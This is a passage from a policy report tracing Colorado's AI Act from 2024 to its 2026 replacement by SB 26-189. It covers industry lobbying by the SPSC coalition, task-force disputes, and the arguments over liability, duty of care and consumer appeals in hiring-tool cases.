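The enacted law let companies withhold trade secrets, but deployers that did so had to tell the consumer and give a basis for withholding the information. The trade groups wanted to extend the exemption to "other confidential or proprietary information". They said that some sensitive information does not meet Colorado's legal definition of a trade secret, and that Connecticut's SB 2 had similar protection.

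According to the *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, the original Colorado bill had included such language, and removing it was a condition for the public-interest groups. They considered "confidential or proprietary" a label that a company could apply to anything. The compromise was an exemption for trade secrets only, with notice to consumers. The groups said they would try to eliminate the exemption completely if industry reopened the compromise. Some information that isn't a trade secret may well deserve protection, but the trade groups' wording had no test for identifying it.

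### What SPSC itself said

SPSC's own known comments on these questions came later, in New Mexico. In October 2025, William Chanes Martinez, an associate attorney at Kingman's firm and counsel to SPSC, testified to legislators there about AI policy. He wanted the state to pass a comprehensive privacy law first, avoid copying the European Union's AI Act, and find consensus on AI before regulating it.

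He said that states had "no shared definition" of an AI system, automated decision-making or a high-risk system, and did not agree on whether a model's builder or its user was responsible for its outcomes. He criticized measures in Texas, Iowa and Minnesota whose definition of AI could cover a spell-checker. Colorado's act used a very similar definition, but most of its duties applied only to high-risk systems.

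His most relevant remark was about Virginia's HB 2094, which also used the phrase "substantial factor". He said the bill went further than others and could cover an algorithm that screened job applicants "even if a human ultimately confirms the result". The remark suggests that SPSC saw the test as broad, but it does not show whether SPSC wanted to narrow the test in Colorado or what wording it would have preferred.

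Chanes Martinez said Colorado's act had passed in 37 days (from introduction to signature) and that Polis's concerns about unrefined definitions had "proved right". He proposed no amendments to the act and did not address the known-risk standard, self-reporting or trade secrets. He described the split between developers and deployers as part of a "growing consensus" and praised the data protection assessments in state privacy laws. SPSC therefore seems to have accepted some kind of assessment in principle, though not necessarily Colorado's annual one.

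SPSC had an earlier chance to be specific when the Colorado Attorney General's Office invited comments before rulemaking, from September 17 to December 30, 2024 (*Colorado Anti-Discrimination in AI law*, 2024). BSA (2024) submitted a comment on December 26. No comment from SPSC has turned up, though one may exist.

### One hiring tool under both texts

Suppose a Colorado company with 60 full-time employees buys a tool that ranks job applicants. Two hundred people apply for a job, and the recruiter reads only the top 20 applications.

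Under the enacted law, the tool is high-risk, because its ranking can change who gets the job. The National Law Review expected employers to "almost certainly be deployers", particularly in hiring. With 60 full-time employees, the company is too big for the small-business exemption. (If 30 of them worked half-time, it would have 45 full-time equivalents and might qualify.)

Under the December draft, the answer is less certain. Hiring is still a consequential decision, but the vendor could argue that it intends the tool only for a preparatory task, since the recruiter assesses the applicants afterwards. That argument seems weak for the 180 people whose applications nobody reads. If it succeeded, neither company would have the law's duties for high-risk systems, and the applicants would not receive the notices. The table is based on the assumption that the argument fails.

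| | Enacted SB 24-205 | December 2024 draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor | Uses reasonable care over known and foreseeable risks; documents the tool for the employer; publishes a summary; reports discrimination risks to the attorney general and deployers | Uses reasonable care over known risks only; provides less documentation; gives the attorney general documents on request, with reasonable cause |
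| Employer | Runs a risk management program; assesses the tool annually and after substantial changes; reports any discrimination it discovers | Runs a risk management program; completes at most one assessment a year; does not have to report itself |
| Applicant, before the decision | Learns that the employer is using the tool, what it is for and how it works in plain language | Learns the same |
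| Applicant, after rejection | Learns the main reasons, how the tool contributed, and the type and source of data; can correct data and appeal | Learns that AI was a substantial factor and which system it was; can complain to the attorney general |

The biggest difference for the applicant comes after rejection. Suppose the tool misread a date and recorded a five-year gap in someone's employment. Under the enacted law, the applicant could find the mistake, correct it and ask for a person to review the decision, while under the draft they would know only that a named system had played a part.

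### What the task force could not settle

The task force met six times between August 2024 and January 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) did not propose amended text. It recommended further talks and sorted the proposed changes into four grades of agreement:

- **Apparent consensus:** A "handful of relatively minor" changes, which the report does not list.
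- **Agreement achievable with more time:** The list of consequential decisions, the exemptions, developers' documentation, and the timing of impact assessments.
- **Agreement dependent on other changes:** The definitions of algorithmic discrimination and substantial modification, disclosure to the attorney general, and the risk management program.
- **Firm disagreement:** The definition of substantial factor, the duty of care, the small-business exemption, the opportunity to cure, trade secrets, consumer appeals, and the scope of rulemaking, possibly along with the law's start date.

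The last group of questions included which systems the law covered and what companies owed the people affected. The members could not even agree on whether to keep the duty of care. The December draft had proposed no change to the small-business threshold of 50 employees, but the public-interest groups considered it much too high compared with those in other civil rights and labor laws.

The report says that consensus or compromise was achievable on "many issues". But Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing* reported that the members had found little to agree on and that the technology and public-interest groups remained deeply divided. The grades fit Byte Back's account better, because even changes to the list of consequential decisions still needed negotiation.

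Industry was also divided. BSA's *Perspectives on AI Regulation* (2024) welcomed the law's focus on high-risk uses and its distinction between developers and deployers. Summit Daily's *Google, Microsoft seem OK with Colorado’s controversial AI law* (2024) reported that representatives of Google, Microsoft and IBM supported the law and suggested changes at the October hearing, while local technology companies were much more hostile.

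Google, Amazon and TechNet, all of which appear on published lists of SPSC's members, gave presentations to the task force under their own names. The task force's report lists no presentation by SPSC.

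## Revision, delay and replacement, 2025 to 2026

After the task force reported, legislators had about three months of the 2025 session left to amend the law. The next regular session would not begin until January 2026, a few weeks before the law was due to take effect on February 1. To amend the law, legislators had to settle questions on which the task force had recorded firm disagreement, but they could postpone it just by changing the date. Over the next 15 months, they tried twice to amend the law, postponed it once and then replaced it.

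### SB 25-318 and the first calls for delay

Rodriguez introduced SB 25-318 on April 28, 2025, nine days before the session ended. The bill would have loosened the 2024 law but kept impact assessments and other duties for deployers. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *What's Next After Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* (2025), stakeholders still considered the definition of a consequential decision too broad, the notices too intrusive, and the monitoring for discrimination technically infeasible.

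Attorney General Weiser called the bill as introduced "inadequate" and recommended a one-year delay if legislators could not fix it in the time left. He wanted to move impact assessments from deployers to developers, exempt startups, and perhaps require deployers only to disclose that they used AI in consequential decisions. He warned that policing so many deployers would be a "massive enforcement challenge" for his office.

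Industry groups also wanted a delay, but many would have disliked Weiser's plan for developers. People who wanted opposite amendments could agree on postponement. A coalition like SPSC, whose members include both Google and Target, might have struggled to take a side on who should do the assessments.

The Senate committee heard the bill on May 5. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) lists nine witnesses, none of whom supported it. Four people from the Colorado Technology Association and one from the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce opposed it. TechNet, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Colorado Bankers Association asked for amendments, and the Colorado AFL-CIO was neutral. Rodriguez, who sat on the committee, then moved to kill his own bill, and the committee agreed, 5 to 2.

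This left the February date in place. According to The Sum & Substance's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations*, Rodriguez had been considering a short delay to April 2026, but industry wanted January 2027. He planned to keep negotiating after the session. The early date kept pressure on industry to compromise, but it left legislators almost no time to act in 2026 if the talks failed.

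A letter to legislators on the day of the hearing also asked for a delay to January 2027. No original copy has been found, so it is not known whether SPSC signed it.

The Colorado Secretary of State's *Lobbyists and their Clients Directory* (2025), dated the day before the bill's introduction, lists Kingman as a registered lobbyist for SPSC, so SPSC could have lobbied on the bill. But the bill's lobbyist register, reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025), has no entry for SPSC, which had registered as "amending" on the original bill in 2024. The missing entry is fairly good evidence that SPSC did not formally lobby on SB 25-318, though the bill lasted only one week, which left little time for anyone to get involved.

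Several SPSC members did register. Amazon, Google, Comcast and TechNet wanted amendments, and T-Mobile was opposed. Verizon had one lobbyist registered as opposing the bill and another as seeking amendments. The health insurer Cigna was the only client registered in support.

### Four bills in a special session

Polis called legislators back on August 21, 2025, mainly to close a budget gap of nearly $1 billion, but he also asked them to reconsider the AI law. They had four bills to choose from, which MultiState's *Lawmakers to Decide the Future of Colorado's AI Law* (2025) and LexBlog (2025) compare:

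- **HB 1009**, from a Republican, would have delayed the law to August 2027 and limited it to decisions about employment or public safety. It would also have exempted businesses with fewer than 250 employees or less than $5 million in annual revenue.
- **SB 8**, from Republican Senator Mark Baisley, would have repealed the law and stated that existing discrimination statutes apply whatever technology a business uses.
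- **HB 1008**, a Democratic bill with some Republican support, would have replaced the law with a duty to tell consumers when they were dealing with AI. It would also have confirmed that the use of AI could lead to liability under existing discrimination law.
- **SB 4**, from Rodriguez and Representative Brianna Titone, would have replaced the law with an "AI Sunshine Act" based on disclosure. This is the bill that became SB 25B-004.

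The Sunshine Act dropped much of what industry had attacked, including the duty of reasonable care and the requirements that deployers have risk management programs and complete impact assessments. Developers would have had to analyze whether foreseeable uses of their systems could violate civil rights or consumer protection law, and tell deployers how they had reduced those risks. Deployers would have had to tell people about the personal characteristics behind a decision, including up to 20 that most influenced the output.

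In exchange, Rodriguez wanted the law to cover more systems and more companies. The bill applied to systems that merely assisted or informed a human decision, so it avoided the dispute over what counted as a substantial factor. It also dropped the exemption for small businesses and made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable for violations, so the state could recover the full amount from either one.

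Industry's response was mostly negative. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) told Rodriguez that the draft was "not a workable solution" and asked for a delay until at least 2027. Republican Senator Lisa Frizell, who preferred the House disclosure bill, called the draft a "business killer".

The bill had many more supporters in committee than SB 25-318. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025) lists 26 witnesses in support, including people from AARP, the ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado AFL-CIO. Fourteen asked for amendments, including two officials from Polis's administration, and three opposed the bill. The committee passed it 4 to 3.

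SPSC did not testify. Two of its member associations testified on the same afternoon, TechNet to amend the bill and NetChoice against it. An early copy of the lobbyist register, FastDemocracy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025), has entries dated August 20 to 25 and does not list SPSC, although SPSC may have registered later.

NetChoice also signed a joint letter on August 21, TechFreedom's *Please Pause and Improve Colorado's AI Law (SB 24-205)* (2025), with CCIA and a group of mostly free-market think tanks. They wanted a pause until August 2027 so that legislators could debate the law and the attorney general could write detailed rules. SPSC did not sign. In 2024 it had signed a letter warning that delay alone would not reduce the law's risks. The August signatories partly addressed that concern by also asking for changes to the law's scope.

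### How the compromise failed

By Sunday, August 24, leading Democrats believed they had a deal. It would have simplified the disclosures, let consumers correct information about themselves and changed how developers and deployers shared liability, according to the Alamosa Citizen's *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state's AI law*. The deal had collapsed by Monday morning, mainly over liability.

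Rodriguez told the Senate that "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability", The Colorado Sun reported. He said that business, labor, educators and consumer advocates had all come together. Titone gave the same explanation in The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*, complaining that technology companies refused to be responsible for their own products. BSA confirmed that it was unhappy with the deal, which it said "fell short".

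Local businesses were more divided over the deal than Rodriguez suggested. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce called the joint liability provision "harmful" that week and urged legislators to vote against it, according to Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025). The chamber was concerned about higher legal risk for all businesses, not only developers.

The argument against joint liability is that a developer does not deal with the consumer and cannot control what a customer does with its product. The Sunshine Act as introduced partly addressed this by excusing a developer if the misuse was unforeseeable and the developer had specifically prohibited it. A developer could still have had to pay the full amount for a customer's foreseeable misuse. But a small employer that buys a scoring tool usually cannot inspect the model, and putting all the liability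 on the employer would give the developer, which is best able to find a defect, the least reason to look for it. Dividing fault according to each company's conduct would have addressed both concerns better than joint liability, and legislators later chose something close to that.

After the deal fell through, Rodriguez reduced SB 25B-004 to a change of date. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) delayed the AI Act's requirements from February 1 to June 30, 2026, but kept a title about transparency for algorithmic systems. The Senate passed it 35 to 0 and the House 48 to 14, according to FastDemocracy's *Concerning measures effective no later than June 30, 2026* (2025). Titone did not vote for it. Polis signed the bill on August 28.

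The delay was five months, much less than the year or more that most industry groups had wanted. It gave legislators the whole 2026 regular session, which ended in mid-May, before any duties began. It also kept the deadline close enough that industry could not simply wait.

### The working group and SB 26-189

By March 2026, a working group that Polis had convened was preparing a replacement. Supporters later told legislators that the replacement had taken six months and hundreds of hours, according to Reed Smith's *SB 26-189 Colorado legislature kicks off CAIA rewrite race* (2026).

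Federal pressure on the state was growing at the same time. President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that criticized state laws on algorithmic discrimination. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the Colorado law in federal court, and the case led to a stay of enforcement because the working group's bill was likely to replace the law, not because of a ruling on the merits, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

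Rodriguez and Senate President James Coleman introduced the group's bill, SB 26-189, on May 1. Polis signed it on May 14, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The replacement took 13 days from introduction to signature, while SB 24-205, which industry had criticized as rushed, took 37. Both bills had been drafted over months, so the time they spent in the legislature seems to have mattered less than who took part before introduction.

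The bill's supporters included people who had been on opposite sides in August. Frizell, Titone and Baisley, who had wanted to repeal the 2024 law outright, all cosponsored it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists no opposing witnesses. The Colorado Technology Association, which had opposed SB 25-318 and asked for amendments to the Sunshine Act, testified in support, as did the ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Hospital Association, one of SPSC's co-signatories in 2024. The committee approved the bill 5 to 0.

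SPSC did not testify at that hearing. No lobbyist register for SB 26-189 has turned up, so its position on the bill is unknown.

Rodriguez has charged that industry money defeated his law. Colorado's bill registers list lobbyists, clients and positions but not spending, so they cannot confirm or refute this. The events of August 2025 do support the narrower claim that technology companies could stop a deal other groups had accepted. Money may explain some of that power, but so may the governor's reservations and legislators' fear of driving businesses away.

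### What industry won and what it did not

The new law covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT). The Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), defines ADMT as technology that processes personal data and uses computation to generate outputs such as predictions, rankings and scores. Ballard Spahr's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) calls the new law narrower than the old framework because it focuses on technology that businesses use to "materially influence" a consequential decision.

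According to Hunton's *Colorado AI Act Amended and Effective Date Delayed*, developers must still give deployers information about their products, and consumers keep some rights to correct data and obtain human review. The table compares the new law with the draft that the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce wrote in December 2024. SPSC is not known to have endorsed that draft.

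| | What the three trade groups wanted | SB 26-189 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination | A definition tied to existing anti-discrimination law | No separate framework for algorithmic discrimination; existing law still applies |
| Systems covered | New exclusions, including for preparatory tasks | ADMT that materially influences a consequential decision |
| Duty of reasonable care | Known risks only for developers; full protection for companies that met the specific requirements | No such duty |
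| Developers' documentation | Fewer items | Intended and harmful uses, categories of training data, and instructions for oversight |
| Correction and appeal | Complaints to the attorney general in place of appeals | Correction and meaningful human review, in limited circumstances |
| Time to cure a violation | 90 days | 60 days in the bill as introduced; the cure period ends in 2030 |
| Rulemaking | No new requirements by rule | Attorney general must adopt rules by January 1, 2027 |

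Industry got more than it had asked for on the duty of care, since the draft would have kept a weakened version, and may have done so on risk management as well. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Colorado Legislature Doubles Back on Risk-Based AI Act*, describe a shift from a prescriptive, risk-based approach to a "more limited, disclosure-focused model".

Industry did worse on appeals and rulemaking. The right to human review survived, although the trade groups had wanted to remove the appeal altogether. The attorney general kept power over the details and now has to write rules by a deadline. That should at least reduce the uncertainty that SPSC and its co-signatories complained about in 2024.

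The liability question ended in a compromise. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *SB26-189* (2026) created no new right for individuals to sue, but it set out how to allocate fault between developers and deployers in discrimination cases under existing law. A developer could therefore still be liable, but not under the joint and several rule that had helped defeat the August deal.

### Retreat or refinement

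Cunningham and Witt's title treats the new law as a retreat, but the sponsors presented it as the end of a long process of improvement. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), they said it struck an "appropriate balance" between protecting consumers and limiting the burden on businesses, and Coleman said it reflected "years of work".

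Both descriptions fit parts of the law. The change looks like refinement for a job applicant whose employment history a hiring tool misread, because that person can still ask to correct the mistake and may be able to have a human review the decision.

The replacement law looks more like a retreat for people harmed by a pattern that no single decision reveals, such as a hiring tool ranking older applicants lower. The 2024 law required the vendor and the employer to use reasonable care to prevent foreseeable discrimination before anyone complained. Existing discrimination law still prohibits some of the same conduct, but the people affected or the state must do more of the work of finding it. The public-interest groups had wanted to replace the duty of care with an outright ban.

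### The remaining disputes

At the bill's committee hearing, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, the Consumer Data Industry Association and the American Innovators Network still asked for amendments. So did Consumer Reports, the worker-rights group Towards Justice and a local of the Communications Workers of America. These last three had earlier supported the Sunshine Act, which suggests that they wanted a stronger law. The Federal Trade Commission, by contrast, thought Colorado had not narrowed its law enough, according to Arnold & Porter.

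Some of these disputes have moved to the rulemaking. In comments on July 13, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2026) asked the state to clarify ambiguities in the law and make the rules work with existing state and federal privacy frameworks. The attorney general's draft rules followed, with a hearing on October 26, 2026. The phrase "materially influence" may prove especially important because it largely replaces "substantial factor" from the 2024 law. If a recruiter reads only the 20 applications that a tool ranks highest out of 200, the employer will need to know whether the tool materially influenced the rejection of the other 180.
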